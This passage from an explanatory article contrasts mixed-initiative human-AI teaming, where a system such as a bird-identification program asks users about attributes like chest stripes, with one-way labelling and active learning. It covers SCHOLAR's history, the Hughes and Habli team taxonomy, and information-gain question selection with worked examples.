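# When the AI asks and the person answers: mixed-initiative teaming and how it differs from one-way labelling

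## What it means for a machine to ask and a person to answer

In mixed-initiative teaming, a person and an AI system share a task and either can take the lead. Examples include a robot and its operator searching a collapsed building, or a program and a student going over a lesson. In the form most relevant to giving advice, the system asks the person questions about the problem, uses the answers to make a recommendation, and explains its reasons. The person usually makes the decision.

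Someone might photograph a small brown sparrow and use an identification program to find out its species. The program narrows the possibilities to Le Conte's sparrow and the Savannah sparrow but can't settle between them, so it asks whether the chest is striped. The person looks at the picture again and answers yes. The program then names the Savannah sparrow and explains that a striped chest makes that species more likely than Le Conte's. The person can accept this, or check a field guide and disagree.

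The exchange is fictional, but working systems contain all its parts. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, built a program that tells these two species apart by six features, including a striped chest. In their illustration, the program misses the stripes and gets the bird wrong, then corrects its answer after a person, without being asked, marks the chest as striped. Branson, Van Horn and colleagues (2014), in *The Ignorant Led by the Blind*, built a website and an iPad app that ask for such information. The user uploads a photograph, and the app asks them to click on the bird's head or name its main colour. In one run, it identifies the bird as a Blue-headed Vireo.

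A striped chest is an attribute, a property of the case that someone can describe. "Savannah sparrow" is the label, the final category. In medicine, the hour when a pain began would be an attribute and the diagnosis a label. The distinction matters because anyone can pick out a bird's parts and colours, as Branson and colleagues point out, but few people have the experience or memory to name 200 species, and a computer can draw on a large database. *Multiclass Recognition and Part Localization with Humans in the Loop* (Wah and colleagues, 2011) describes an earlier version of the system, designed for users who can't identify the bird alone but can answer a question about its chest.

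Initiative is control over what happens next in an exchange, whether by asking, proposing or acting. In the sparrow case, the person has it first, when they submit a photograph. It passes to the program when the program asks about the chest, and returns to the person at the end, when they decide whether to believe the program's answer.

The exchange has four roles. Asking is choosing what information to seek and requesting it. Responding is supplying that information, or saying that it isn't available, for example because the bird's chest is out of view. Recommending is proposing a label or a course of action, and explaining is giving the reasons for it. The system usually asks, recommends and explains, and the person responds, but the roles can switch. If the photographer asks why the bird isn't a Le Conte's, the program has to respond.

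The final decision is a separate matter and mostly stays with the person. *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (Hughes and Habli, 2026) reviews 53 experimental papers and lists what the person and the AI did in each. In 18 studies, the person accepted or rejected an AI recommendation and made the final call. The AI advised in 32 studies and the person in 4, while the person managed others in 20 studies and the AI in 2.

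Two better-known arrangements lack this back-and-forth. The first is one-way labelling, in which people supply labels or ratings that train a model but get no help with a task of their own. The bird programs depend on it. Much of this research uses CUB-200-2011, a public collection of photographs that records 312 yes-or-no attributes for 11,788 birds. *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026) explains that the collection stores each attribute as a part, a property and a value, such as wing, colour and brown. Bogani and colleagues used 28,470 attribute values from the collection to train their program's feature detector. Someone who ticks "striped" for such a collection gives the same answer as the photographer in the field, but doesn't find out what bird they saw.

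The second is unguided use, in which the person decides what to tell the system and what to ask it, and the system mostly responds. The photographer types "small brown bird in a field, what is it?" into a chatbot and gets an answer limited by that description. The weak point, identified by Yu, Chen and colleagues (2019) in *Interactive Classification by Asking Informative Questions*, is that people leave things out of a request because they don't know the subject well. Hardly anyone mentions chest stripes unless they already know that stripes matter. The alternative is guided questioning, where the system leads by asking for information before or while it advises.

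The two contrasts each raise a question. The first is how answering a system's question differs from labelling a picture for it, when the answer, "yes, striped", is the same in both settings. Definitions can settle much of this. The second is whether people are better off with a system that leads by asking than with one that waits for them to ask, and answering it requires trials.

### Where "mixed initiative" comes from

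Early writers on computing assumed that initiative belonged to people. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, Licklider (1960) wrote that in past man-machine systems the human operator supplied the initiative and direction, while the machine only extended the operator's reach. He hoped for a closer partnership.

The earliest known use of "mixed-initiative" came ten years later, according to Jiang and Arkin (2015), in *Mixed-Initiative Human-Robot Interaction*. The source is a paper by Jaime Carbonell, who worked at the research company Bolt Beranek and Newman in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Carbonell (1970), in *AI in CAI*, described a set of teaching programs called SCHOLAR, whose first subject was the geography of South America. (CAI stands for computer-assisted instruction.)

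Conventional teaching programs of the time ran on "frames", which were pieces of text, questions and anticipated answers that a teacher had typed in beforehand. They could not answer a question the teacher had not foreseen. SCHOLAR instead used a network of facts, which it handled as triples of object, attribute and value, such as Chile, language, Spanish. This is nearly the format of the bird collection. SCHOLAR could ask a student for the language of Chile, or look up the value if the student asked. Because it could use the same stored fact to ask or to answer, Carbonell could promise a dialogue "with questions and answers from both sides".

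In a transcript in Bobrow (1970), *Natural Communication with Computers III*, a student has just given the wrong area for Brazil. SCHOLAR moves on and states an area for Paraguay, which the student must mark correct or incorrect. The student instead asks for the area of Brazil. SCHOLAR supplies it, then tells him to answer the question he skipped, and he does. Later he types a command that switches the program into a mode where it only answers questions. The mixed-initiative mode fell between this mode and a test mode.

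Students found uses for this freedom. *Comparison of Two Teaching Strategies in Computer-Assisted Instruction* (Collins, 1974) reproduces a dialogue in which SCHOLAR asks for the capital of Chile and the student replies by asking for some Chilean cities. The program lists eight, with Santiago first, and invites the student to answer or ask something else. The student answers "Santiago", and SCHOLAR praises the answer.

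It is less clear whether the freedom helped anyone learn. Collins ran three experiments with eight high-school students each. Every student learned about two countries from a tutorial version of SCHOLAR and two from a version that presented a block of facts and then tested the student. Students learned more from the tutorial version, and the difference was significant in the first two experiments. Most of the advantage came from going over the material a second time in more depth, and letting students ask questions added only a little. The samples were tiny and the experiments covered a narrow kind of learning, but results from the first system called "mixed-initiative" give no strong reason to think that mixing initiative is valuable in itself.

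Although the same terms describe both programs, SCHOLAR asked questions to test the student and already had almost all the answers, whereas the sparrow program asks about the chest to get information it lacks. Carbonell did consider having SCHOLAR ask for help. *Did Scholar, the TEL environment of the 70s, involve adaptivity or personnalisation?* (Balacheff, 2012) quotes a line from the 1970 paper suggesting that the system could "ask for help" when a student's errors needed a complicated diagnosis. Carbonell died in 1973, before he could develop the program further. By then, SCHOLAR's dialogue had inspired the consultation dialogue of MYCIN, a medical advice program, as Clancey recounts in *From GUIDON to NEOMYCIN and HERACLES in Twenty Short Lessons*.

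Researchers have never agreed on a definition of mixed-initiative interaction. By the late 1990s, some were arguing for software agents that would do everything for the user, and others for interfaces that left the user in control. *Mixed-Initiative Interaction*, an article in *IEEE Intelligent Systems*, presented mixed initiative as a more productive way to frame that dispute. Jiang and Arkin collect the main proposed definitions. James Allen wanted each party to do what it does best, with roles open to negotiation as the work goes on. Eric Horvitz, who published design principles for such systems in 1999, stressed that contributions from user and software should interleave efficiently. Robin Cohen and colleagues asked what initiative is and gave several answers, including control over the flow of a conversation and the power to carry out a task.

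Jiang and Arkin, writing about robots, add a stricter test under which an initiative is mixed only when each party has the authority to seize it from the other. They complain that many so-called mixed systems let the human take over from the robot but never the reverse.

Some question-asking systems fail the test for the opposite reason, because the program has too much control. In Yu and colleagues' system, the person starts by describing the bird in their own words. The program then picks every question, offers a fixed set of answers, and decides when to stop and name the bird. The person can't ask anything back. A looser definition, which requires only that each side take the lead at some point, includes this system, and most work on guided questioning counts as mixed-initiative only under that definition. But "mixed" can then describe an exchange that the machine controls almost from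 start to finish.

### What "teaming" adds

Exchanging questions is not enough to make a person and an AI system a team. Hughes and Habli start from a broad definition of human-AI teaming, in which one or more people and one or more AI systems work interdependently towards a shared goal. Each side is supposed to act as a team member and bring abilities the other lacks. They also quote a longer definition, which adds roles that adapt along the way, shared awareness of the situation, and trust.

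Some of this fits the sparrow exchange well. Both sides have the same goal, insofar as a program can have one, and each contributes something different. But *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) holds that truly shared action needs a goal that both partners represent and are jointly committed to, and it's doubtful that a bird-identification program is committed to anything. The same paper treats teaming as partly a perception in the person's mind, and people can see software as a teammate whether or not it is one.

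Calling a person and an AI a "team" also does not guarantee good results. *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026) cites evidence that people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. When the pair does better than either could alone, researchers call it complementary performance. Most people hope for this when they use the word "team", but only measurement can show whether a pair has achieved it.

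Hughes and Habli wanted to know what the experiments on human-AI teams had in common. They searched three databases for papers from before April 2025 and ended up with 53, containing 54 studies. They classified each team by how its members depended on one another, whether they could swap roles, who led, and how communication flowed. Five kinds of team accounted for most of the studies.

| Kind of team | Members | How they work together | Example | Studies |
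|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI assistant | One person, one AI | In turn: the AI recommends, the person decides | Sorting photographs of objects and dog breeds | 18 |
| Ad hoc dependency | Three or more | All at once, in different roles | Human pilot, human photographer and AI navigator | 11 |
| Ad hoc forced dependency | One person, one AI | Back and forth, in different roles, with one in charge | Filling orders in the cooking game *Overcooked* | 6 |
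| Paired equanimity | One person, one AI | Back and forth, in the same role | Scoring goals in the game *Rocket League* | 4 |
| Group equanimity | Three or more | All at once, in the same role | Agreeing on answers to a quiz | 3 |

The assistant and the *Rocket League* partner are both described as part of a human-AI team, though the two arrangements have almost nothing in common beyond the number of players. Hughes and Habli conclude that a finding about one kind of team is unlikely to transfer to another. They also struggle to say why the AI in the largest group counts as a teammate, since the person could do the whole job alone and keeps control throughout. If the definition of a team required a teammate with unique abilities, 25 of the 54 studies would not qualify.

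The doubt that results transfer between kinds of team seems right as a default, but it rests on classification. The review reports no case of a result from one kind of team failing in another. One researcher coded the papers, using a scheme designed for all-human teams, and the search found only papers with "human-AI team" in the title or keywords. Work on systems that ask questions often goes by other names, such as interactive classification, so this search would miss it.

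On the features that Hughes and Habli used, guided questioning is closer to forced dependency than to the assistant type, even though the system recommends and the person decides. The two sides go back and forth, and forced dependency often arises because one side has information the other lacks. Here, the photographer can see the chest and the program has the species descriptions. The fit is loose, since a program with a good enough photograph might not need to ask. The review found only six studies of forced dependency, three of which had people playing teamwork games. It found 18 assistant studies, but in a typical one the AI labels a dog and a person accepts or overrules the label. Behaviour in such studies may be a poor guide to how people behave after answering four questions about a bird.

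## How asking differs from one-way labelling

The answer "striped" can train a model or help identify the bird in a photograph. Following a label through training shows how these two uses differ.

### The labelling loop

Labelling starts with a pool of unlabelled examples, such as a folder of sparrow photographs. Someone picks an example, a person labels it, and the developers retrain the model on all the labels so far. The cycle repeats until the budget runs out or the model is good enough. The pick can be random, but in active learning the model's latest predictions determine which examples come next.

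Labelling a random sample works badly when a category is rare. Lewis and Gale (1994), in *A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers*, considered a category that covers one text in 1,000 and a limit of 500 labelled texts. A random sample of that size will usually contain no member of the category, so the model has no examples of it to learn from. They proposed uncertainty sampling, which selects for labelling the examples that the current model is least sure about. With two categories, these are the examples whose estimated probability of belonging to either one is closest to 0.5.

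Suppose a model has to tell Savannah sparrows from Le Conte's sparrows in three unlabelled photographs. It puts the probability of a Savannah sparrow at 0.97 for photograph A, 0.52 for B and 0.08 for C. Uncertainty sampling sends B to the labeller. The model is probably already right about A and C, so labels for them would change little. Herde, Huseljic and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey on Cost Types, Interaction Schemes, and Annotator Performance Models*, give entropy as a common measure of uncertainty, and it also works for more than two categories. The formula is $H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$, where $p_i$ is the probability of category $i$. Photograph A scores 0.19 bits, B almost exactly 1 and C 0.40, so entropy also selects B.

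Lewis and Gale tested uncertainty sampling on the titles of 319,463 news stories, with ten rare categories. Each run began with three known members of a category and added four labels at a time until the model had 999. Uncertainty sampling cut the labels needed for a given level of performance by a factor of up to 500. The program took the labels from keywords that the news agency had already attached to the stories, so nobody labelled stories during the test.

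Active learning researchers often call the labeller an "oracle". Herde and colleagues list three assumptions behind traditional active learning: a single labeller is always available and always right, every answer costs the same, and every question asks for the category of one example. They compare about 60 methods that drop at least one of these assumptions, for instance by choosing among several labellers with different skills. None of the three concerns how the labeller benefits, because the aim is to train a good model cheaply.

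Much chatbot training follows the process described in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026), in which labellers see two responses to the same prompt and label the one they prefer as better. Developers use these labels to train a reward model, a program that scores responses. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) gives the probability that people prefer response 1 to response 2 as $1/(1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)})$, where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the two scores. The probability is 50% when the scores are equal and 73% when response 1 scores one point higher. Developers fit the scores to the labellers' choices, then train the chatbot to produce responses that score well.

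Active learning can choose which pairs people are asked to compare. The original version of this method kept several reward models and asked people about the pairs on which the models disagreed most. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) treats the choice of labeller as part of the same problem, since some people are more reliable than others. With current language models, careful selection may not help much. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) compared pairs picked for uncertainty with the same number of pairs picked at random, and found the random pairs hard to outperform.

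However the developers pick the pairs, the rater has no problem of their own to solve. For example, a rater comparing two responses about how to treat a rash doesn't have the rash.

### Five points of difference

Guided questioning differs from one-way labelling in when the answer takes effect, what the system asks, who benefits, what the person gets back, and who decides.

| | One-way labelling | Teaming through guided questions |
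|---|---|---|
| When the answer takes effect | Later, after retraining | At once, on the case in hand |
| What the system asks | Usually for the label | Usually for attributes |
| Who benefits | Developers and future users | The person who answers |
| What the person gets back | Perhaps payment | A recommendation, with reasons |
| Who decides | Developers decide how to use the model | The person usually decides what to do about the case |

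What the system asks affects who can answer. A labeller has to know what the model is supposed to learn, so someone who can't tell a Savannah sparrow from a Le Conte's sparrow can't label a photograph of either one. The same person can still say whether the bird has a striped chest. In teaming, the program already has the knowledge of species that a labeller would have to supply.

This row of the table is also the least reliable for telling the two arrangements apart. The workers who built the bird collection reported attributes too, but they were labelling. The rows on who benefits and what comes back distinguish them better.

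Choosing good questions is therefore not enough to make a system a teammate. Active learning also chooses its questions, but Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, call the standard exchange "completely opaque" to the user, who supplies a label without seeing what the model predicted or what the label changed. For example, the person who labels photograph B never learns that the model gave it a score of 0.52.

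### Labels, attributes and rules

A system's questions can differ in content and timing. In a label query, the system asks for the category. *Asking useful questions*, by Rothe, Lake and Gureckis, gives "What is this?" as the standard form. In an attribute query, the system asks about a property of the case, such as whether a bird's chest is striped. It can ask either kind of question during training or at decision time, when someone is waiting for an answer about a particular bird. Asking "What species is this?" is ordinary labelling during training, but at decision time it amounts to asking an expert to take over.

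"Feature queries" in the research literature complicate this because they usually ask for a rule. *Explainable Active Learning (XAL)* (Ghai, Liao and colleagues, 2020) describes a tool, DUALIST, that asks people whether a document is about baseball or hockey and which words suggest baseball. The equivalent for birds would be "Do chest stripes help to tell sparrows apart?" Answering that takes some knowledge of sparrows, while answering "Is this chest striped?" only takes a look at the bird. The paper also mentions methods that ask people to fill in missing attributes of training examples. Such a question could have the same wording as the sparrow program's, but the answer would go into a training set.

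Rothe and colleagues suspected that people often prefer richer questions to label queries. Cakmak and Thomaz (2012) found evidence of this in *Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions*. They showed 12 people videos of simple tasks, such as building a "sandwich" from coloured circles, and let them ask questions before and while trying each task themselves. The learners asked roughly 41 questions each over four tasks. Of these, 82% were feature queries, such as "Can I use other colors?" Only 14% were label queries, which here meant asking whether an action was correct, and 4% were requests for a demonstration.

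Cakmak and Thomaz then had 18 people teach a humanoid robot called Simon to pour cereal, salt a salad and pour soda. Simon asked each person two questions of each kind. Thirteen of the 18 thought the feature queries were the smartest. Ten found label queries the easiest to answer, though the differences in ease were not statistically significant. On average, people took 3.3 seconds to answer a label query, 7.2 seconds to answer a feature query and 24 seconds to respond to a request for a demonstration. A few people had trouble understanding the feature queries, and without those people the average for feature queries was 4.1 seconds.

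The researchers scripted Simon's questions and always paired each kind with the same skill. No learning algorithm used the answers, so the experiment measured how people perceived the questions and can't show which kind would have taught a robot most. Simon also asked about rules ("Can I pour at different heights?") rather than facts about a particular case, so the experiment is weak evidence that people will like questions about a bird's chest.

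Another way to get more from a labeller is to ask for comparisons. A yes-or-no label carries at most one bit of information. In *Beyond Labels*, Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested two richer types of question for sorting words into positive and negative. In a selection query, the person sees several words, picks the most positive or most negative one, and labels it. In a ranking query, the person puts all the words in order and marks where the positive ones end. With four words, a selection query has eight possible answers and a ranking query has 120.

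The model needed far fewer interactions when the questions were richer. To reach 75% accuracy, it needed about 1,300 plain labels, even with active learning used to choose the words, but only about 500 selections from four words or 196 rankings of four words.

Time is a fairer measure than the number of interactions, because ranking is slow. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues timed people recruited online, keeping data from 83 for selection and 63 for ranking. Their fitted times were 4.4 seconds for a label, 6.5 for a selection from four words and 17.3 for a ranking of four. Multiplied by the number of interactions each method needs, these times come to roughly 95 minutes of labelling, 54 minutes of selecting or 57 minutes of ranking. Compared with labelling, ranking saves about 85% of the interactions but only about 40% of the time, and selection saves slightly more time. When the researchers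 chose the question type and number of words to gain the most information per second, the saving in time rose to more than 57%.

These savings are projections, because the model was trained by simulated annotators rather than by the people who provided the response times. The simulation drew its answers from existing word ratings and did not account for fatigue or boredom. Even if the savings hold up with real people, the benefit to the labeller is less time spent labelling.

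### Interruptions and explanations

Human labellers get bored, and they can ignore a question. In *Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners*, Cakmak, Chao and Thomaz (2010) note that most of the reported gains from active learning came from automated oracles rather than people. They had 24 people use paper shapes to teach a robot, Simon, simple concepts such as "house", which meant any pink triangle on top of any square. Simon could ask the teacher to swap one of the two pieces, which produced a new example for the teacher to label.

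Each person taught Simon in four modes. In one, Simon never asked questions. In another, it asked after every label. In a third, which the researchers called "mixed initiative", it asked only after a label from which it learned nothing new, or once it could learn nothing from at least 80% of the possible examples. In the last, it asked only when the teacher said, "Do you have any questions?"

Without questions, only six of the 24 people taught the concept exactly. The three modes with questions all produced significantly better learning and did not differ significantly from one another. Some of the gain may have come from practice, since everyone taught without questions first. Each mode also used a different concept, and some may have been easier.

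The modes differed more in how they felt to the teachers. The mode with constant questions made teachers feel significantly less in control than any other mode. One teacher found it "really easy because I didn't have to think", but others felt bombarded or sidelined. When teachers had to choose between the mixed-initiative mode and the mode in which they invited the questions, two-thirds preferred to invite them.

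People answered a larger share of Simon's questions when it asked constantly than when it asked occasionally, the opposite of what Cakmak and colleagues expected. This is probably because Simon could change only one piece at a time, so some of its requests were just steps toward a useful example, and it already had the answers to them. These requests made up a larger share of the questions in the two quieter modes, and people noticed. Among the questions whose answers would have given Simon new information, people declined a larger share in the constant mode.

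The third mode's name fits because control over the next example passed back and forth. But the answers were used only to train the robot. A system can mix initiative and still be labelling, so the rows on benefit and return matter more than who asks.

Another remedy is to give the labeller information in return. Teso and Kersting designed a loop in which each question comes with the model's prediction and an explanation of it, and the person can correct either. Suppose the model correctly identifies a Savannah sparrow, but its explanation highlights the grass behind the bird. The person marks the grass as irrelevant. The system then makes copies of the photograph with different backgrounds and the same label, and trains the model on those as well.

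Ghai and colleagues tested how people respond to explanations in such a loop. They recruited 36 people online to judge from census details whether someone earned more than $80,000 a year. Twelve only gave labels, 12 also saw the model's prediction, and 12 saw the prediction with a bar chart of the factors behind it. Everyone labelled 20 profiles for a model that had barely started training and 20 for one that had learned from 200 labels.

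The explanations did not produce better models. The early models ended at 67% accuracy with plain labelling and 64% in each of the other groups, and the differences in improvement were not significant. With 12 people per group, the study could easily have missed a modest effect. Explanations did help people judge the models, as those who saw them trusted the early model less and the later one more. But explanations increased overreliance among people who had done poorly in the practice rounds, who agreed more often with wrong predictions.

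In the group that only gave labels, people's accuracy fell from 67% with the early model to 54% with the later one, not much better than chance. Uncertainty sampling had worked as intended, but by then it was picking profiles that were hard for people too. When a case is hard to label, a question about one of its attributes can still be easy, because a person who struggles to name a bird may see its chest clearly.

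Labellers in this experiment got more back than most do, because they saw explanations of how a model had predicted a stranger's income. They still had no decision of their own to make and received no advice.

### Borderline cases

Some systems look like conversation partners but only collect labels. In *Socially situated artificial intelligence enables learning from human interaction*, Krishna, Lee and colleagues (2022) describe an agent that posted questions under people's Instagram photographs, such as "What are the light posts made of?", and used the answers to train a vision model. The researchers argued that people don't want to serve as oracles, so the agent had to learn which questions they would answer. It chose questions by a weighted sum of scores for the vision model's uncertainty and the chance of a useful reply.

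Over eight months and 236,000 interactions, the share of the agent's questions that got an informative reply rose from 22% to 33%. When human editors reworded the questions, the share was 37%. A version that chose questions only by uncertainty, as ordinary active learning does, ended with informative replies to 12.3%, having drifted towards long, difficult questions, such as whether some tools were for left-handed or right-handed people. A version that chose questions only by the chance of a reply got the most answers, but it kept asking about colours and times of day, and its vision model didn't improve. The agent that used both criteria reached 39.4% accuracy on a test set, compared with 31.4% for ordinary active learning.

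Stanford HAI's news article *Is This a Deer I See?* (2022) gives the example of a photograph of an unfamiliar animal. "What type of animal is that?" may get a sarcastic answer or none, while "Is that a dog I see?" is more likely to prompt the correction that it's a deer. The article states that the agent "effectively achieves labeling by asking questions", which seems right. The agent asked politely, often about attributes, but the person who posted the photograph already knew it was a deer and got nothing back except a message, two days later, about the study.

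A useful test for such cases is to imagine the developers switching off retraining. The Instagram agent's questions would then have no purpose, but the sparrow program would still name the bird.

In other systems, a person's answer both trains the model and helps that person. Lewis and Gale describe relevance feedback, in which someone searching a collection of documents marks which results are relevant. The marks are used to retrain the search model, which then finds that person better documents. Ghai and colleagues mention a similar case, in which people label their own email to train a spam filter. The person who answers benefits, as in teaming, but the benefit comes through retraining and mostly affects later messages. These systems fall between the two columns of the table, and assigning them to either would be arbitrary.

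Helping the searcher and training the model call for different questions. A searcher wants to see the documents most likely to be relevant, so relevance feedback asks about those. Lewis and Gale point out that this trains the model poorly, because it tends to pick redundant examples and works less well as the model improves. Better training examples are documents whose estimated probability of relevance is near 0.5, many of which the searcher would find useless.

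The same choice would arise if a sparrow program saved its users' answers for training. The photographer needs a question that separates the two species still in contention. But if the program makes most of its mistakes on bills, the developers might learn more from a question about the bill, even when both species have the same one.

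## Choosing which attribute to ask about

The best question to ask the photographer is the one whose answer is likely to narrow down the species the most. A program can estimate this before asking by working out how likely each possible answer is and how it would change the odds of each species. Branson, Wah and colleagues built their first bird system on this idea in *Visual Recognition with Humans in the Loop* (2010), and compared it to a game of Twenty Questions. Unlike the person answering in that game, who knows the truth, someone looking at an unfamiliar bird can be wrong, so the program has to allow for mistakes.

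### From a prior to a question

The program starts with a prior, which is a probability for each label before anyone answers a question. In the bird systems, a vision program scores the photograph against every species, and a formula converts the scores into probabilities. The 2010 method works with almost any image-recognition program.

The program also needs a response model, which gives the probability $p(u \mid c)$ that a person gives answer $u$ when the true species is $c$. The model has to cover slips, disagreements over whether a wing is brown or buff, and differences between birds of the same species. Branson and colleagues estimated it from crowd workers' answers about photographs of known species. For a yes-or-no question, their estimate is

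$$p(\text{yes} \mid c) = \frac{n_{\text{yes}} + \beta \bar{p}}{n + \beta}$$

where $n$ is the number of answers about species $c$, $n_{\text{yes}}$ is the number of those that were "yes", $\bar{p}$ is the share of "yes" answers across all species, and $\beta$ is 4. The effect is to add four made-up answers at the average rate, so that a handful of real ones can't make the program certain. If workers saw stripes on 24 of 30 Savannah sparrows and on 20% of all birds, the estimate would be 24.8/34, or 73%.

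When an answer comes in, the program applies Bayes' rule. It multiplies the probability of each species by the probability of that answer for that species, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. After $t$ answers about photograph $x$, this gives

$$p(c \mid x, u_1, \ldots, u_t) \propto p(c \mid x) \prod_{i=1}^{t} p(u_i \mid c)$$

A mistaken answer lowers the probability of the right species without ruling it out, and later answers can bring it back up.

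To compare questions, the program needs a measure of its uncertainty about the species. It uses entropy, as active learning does for unlabelled photographs, here written $H(c)$ and calculated over the species. Entropy is 0 when the program is certain, 1 bit when two species are equally likely, 2 bits for four species and about 7.6 bits for 200. The expected information gain of a question is the current entropy minus the average entropy after the answer:

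$$IG(q) = H(c) - \sum_u p(u)\, H(c \mid u), \qquad p(u) = \sum_c p(u \mid c)\, p(c)$$

For each possible question, the program runs the Bayesian update for every possible answer, computes the resulting entropy, and averages the results, weighted by how likely each answer is. The expected gain is the current entropy minus this average. A surprising answer can increase the entropy, but the expected gain is never negative. The program asks the question with the highest expected gain, updates on the real answer, and repeats the calculation from the new probabilities.

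Some questions take longer to answer than others, so Wah and colleagues divided each question's information gain by the average time people take to answer it, and chose the question with the most bits per second. They assumed that every bit saves the same amount of time later.

Finally, the program needs a rule for when to stop asking. It can stop after a fixed number of questions, when one label's probability passes a set threshold, or when the person chooses. A good rule depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do, which is usually greater in medicine than in birdwatching.

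### A worked example

Suppose four sparrow species, A, B, C and D, are equally likely, so the entropy is 2 bits. The program can ask whether the chest is striped, which is true of A and B. The stripes are faint, and people answer correctly only 80% of the time. The program can also ask about a yellow patch above the eye, which only A has and which people report correctly 95% of the time.

If the person says the chest is striped, A and B rise from 25% to 40% each, while C and D fall to 10% each. Entropy drops from 2 bits to 1.72. A "no" swaps the two pairs' probabilities and leaves the same entropy, so the expected gain is 0.28 bits.

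The answers about the yellow patch are less evenly split. A "yes" has a probability of 0.25 × 0.95 + 0.75 × 0.05, or 27.5%. It would raise the probability of A to 86% and cut entropy to 0.79 bits. A "no" would almost eliminate A but leave the other three at about 33% each, with 1.68 bits of entropy. The weighted average is 1.44 bits, so the expected gain is 0.56 bits, twice that of the chest question.

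| | Striped chest | Yellow patch |
|---|---|---|
| Species with the feature | A and B | A |
| Correct answers | 80% | 95% |
| Gain if people were always right | 1 bit | 0.81 bits |
| Gain with mistakes included | 0.28 bits | 0.56 bits |
| Time to answer | 4 seconds | 10 seconds |
| Gain per second | 0.070 bits | 0.056 bits |

If people never made mistakes, the chest question would be better because it splits the species evenly. A program without a response model would therefore ask the wrong question first. The chest question can become the better choice again when time is taken into account. If people need 10 seconds to zoom in on the eye and only 4 to look at the chest, the chest question provides more information per second.

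### The bird systems in practice

The vision program in the 2014 system looks for 15 body parts, such as the beak and the belly, and examines the colours and textures around each one. When the user clicks on the correct location of a part, the program updates its estimate for that part and shifts its estimates for neighbouring parts. It then scores the species again from the corrected locations.

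The system could choose from 312 yes-or-no questions, 12 multiple-choice questions, 17 questions that accept several answers, and 15 clicks. Questions that accept several answers are hard to evaluate. A wing can have any combination of 15 colours, which makes 32,768 possible answers, so the system uses a random sample of them to estimate the gain. In the 2011 version, people took about 3.0 seconds for a click and 7.6 seconds for an attribute question. The 2014 system usually asked for a click first or not at all, probably because one click was enough to fix the worst errors about where the bird's parts were.

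Branson and colleagues tested the response model with the vision program switched off. If everyone answered as a field guide would, about eight yes-or-no questions would be enough to tell 200 species apart, since eight questions have 256 possible sets of answers. With crowd workers' real answers, a program that took each answer as true never got much above 20% accuracy, because a single inconsistent answer permanently eliminated the right species. With the response model, accuracy kept rising, although the program needed many more than eight questions. It identified one bird even though workers had wrongly described its belly, breast and main colour.

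The main measure was the average time a person would spend answering questions before the right species came top. Wah and colleagues had reached 58.4 seconds in 2011, and the 2014 system took 20.53 seconds. Branson and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to better computer vision and to questions that accept several answers. The rule for choosing questions was the same in both versions, so it can't explain the difference between them. Its value shows up when the rest of the system stays fixed:

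| Version of the 2014 system | Average time |
|---|---|
| Full system, most gain per second | 20.53 seconds |
| Most gain per question | 32.52 seconds |
| Random questions | 42.27 seconds |
| No clicks | 23.06 seconds |
| Yes-or-no questions only | 27.59 seconds |
| No vision program | 76.66 seconds |

These times come from a simulation. Crowd workers had already answered every question about every test photograph, and the researchers replayed their stored answers and response times. The mistakes were therefore real, but the simulated user was unrealistically good at the last step because it stopped as soon as the right species ranked first, never accepted a wrong one, and spent no time checking.

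In a live study, 27 people used the website to identify ten birds each. Twenty of them were computer science students with no experience of birding or the website. They averaged 73.7 seconds per bird and got 54% right. Those who had practised on three photographs beforehand were much faster than those who had practised on one (52.7 seconds against 99.6), with similar accuracy. Three expert birders got 93% right and took 31.9 seconds per bird.

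The novices made most of their mistakes when confirming a species. The program showed its top candidates with example photographs, and people who had never compared sparrows tended to accept one that looked about right. The replayed answers couldn't reveal this problem because the simulated user had no difficulty confirming a species.

Five of the participants also tried an existing online field guide, whatbird.com, where they averaged 219 seconds per bird and made worse mistakes. That result favours the system, though five people is a very small sample. The vision program was right only 30% of the time on its own, so the novices' answers and judgement seem to have helped considerably. The researchers later improved the program until it got about 56% right by itself, slightly more than the novices had managed with the weaker version. Because the live study used the weaker version, we can't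 tell from it how much people would add to the better one.

### Starting from a description

The system that Yu and colleagues built has no photograph to work from, only the person's typed description. A text model compares the description with the name of each species to produce the prior. The response model blends two estimates:

$$p(r \mid q, y) = \lambda\, \hat{p}(r \mid q, y) + (1 - \lambda)\, \tilde{p}(r \mid q, y)$$

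Here $\hat{p}$ comes from counting how often people gave answer $r$ to question $q$ for label $y$, and $\tilde{p}$ is the text model's estimate from the wording, which helps with questions that too few people have answered. When the researchers used counts alone, accuracy in simulation fell from 49% to 40%.

The program learned from simulated conversations when to stop asking questions. At each turn, a small neural network uses the 20 highest label probabilities and the number of questions so far to choose whether to ask or answer. The program earned 20 points for a right answer, lost 10 for a wrong one, and lost half a point for every question. With this scoring, a question is worth asking if it raises the chance of a right answer by more than about 1.7 percentage points.

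Yu and colleagues tested the system with real people as well as simulated ones. People looked at a photograph, described the bird and answered the program's questions without knowing the species. Accuracy was 20% from the description alone and 45% after an average of fewer than three questions. It was 37% when the program always asked five questions, and 28% when the program ignored the description in choosing its questions.

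The simulated results followed the same pattern, rising from 23% to 49%. Random questions reached only 25% in the simulator, so almost all of the benefit came from asking the right questions.

The case for the learned stopping rule is less clear. In simulation, stopping at a fixed probability gave 41% and stopping after a fixed number of questions gave 39%, compared with 49% for the full system. But the training that produced the stopping rule also tuned part of the response model, and that tuning may account for some of the advantage. In most of the remaining errors, the system confused close relatives, which are common in a collection with 21 kinds of sparrow and 25 kinds of warbler.

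When the same method chose help pages for a phone company's customers, accuracy with real people rose from 30% to 57%.

### Concept bottleneck models

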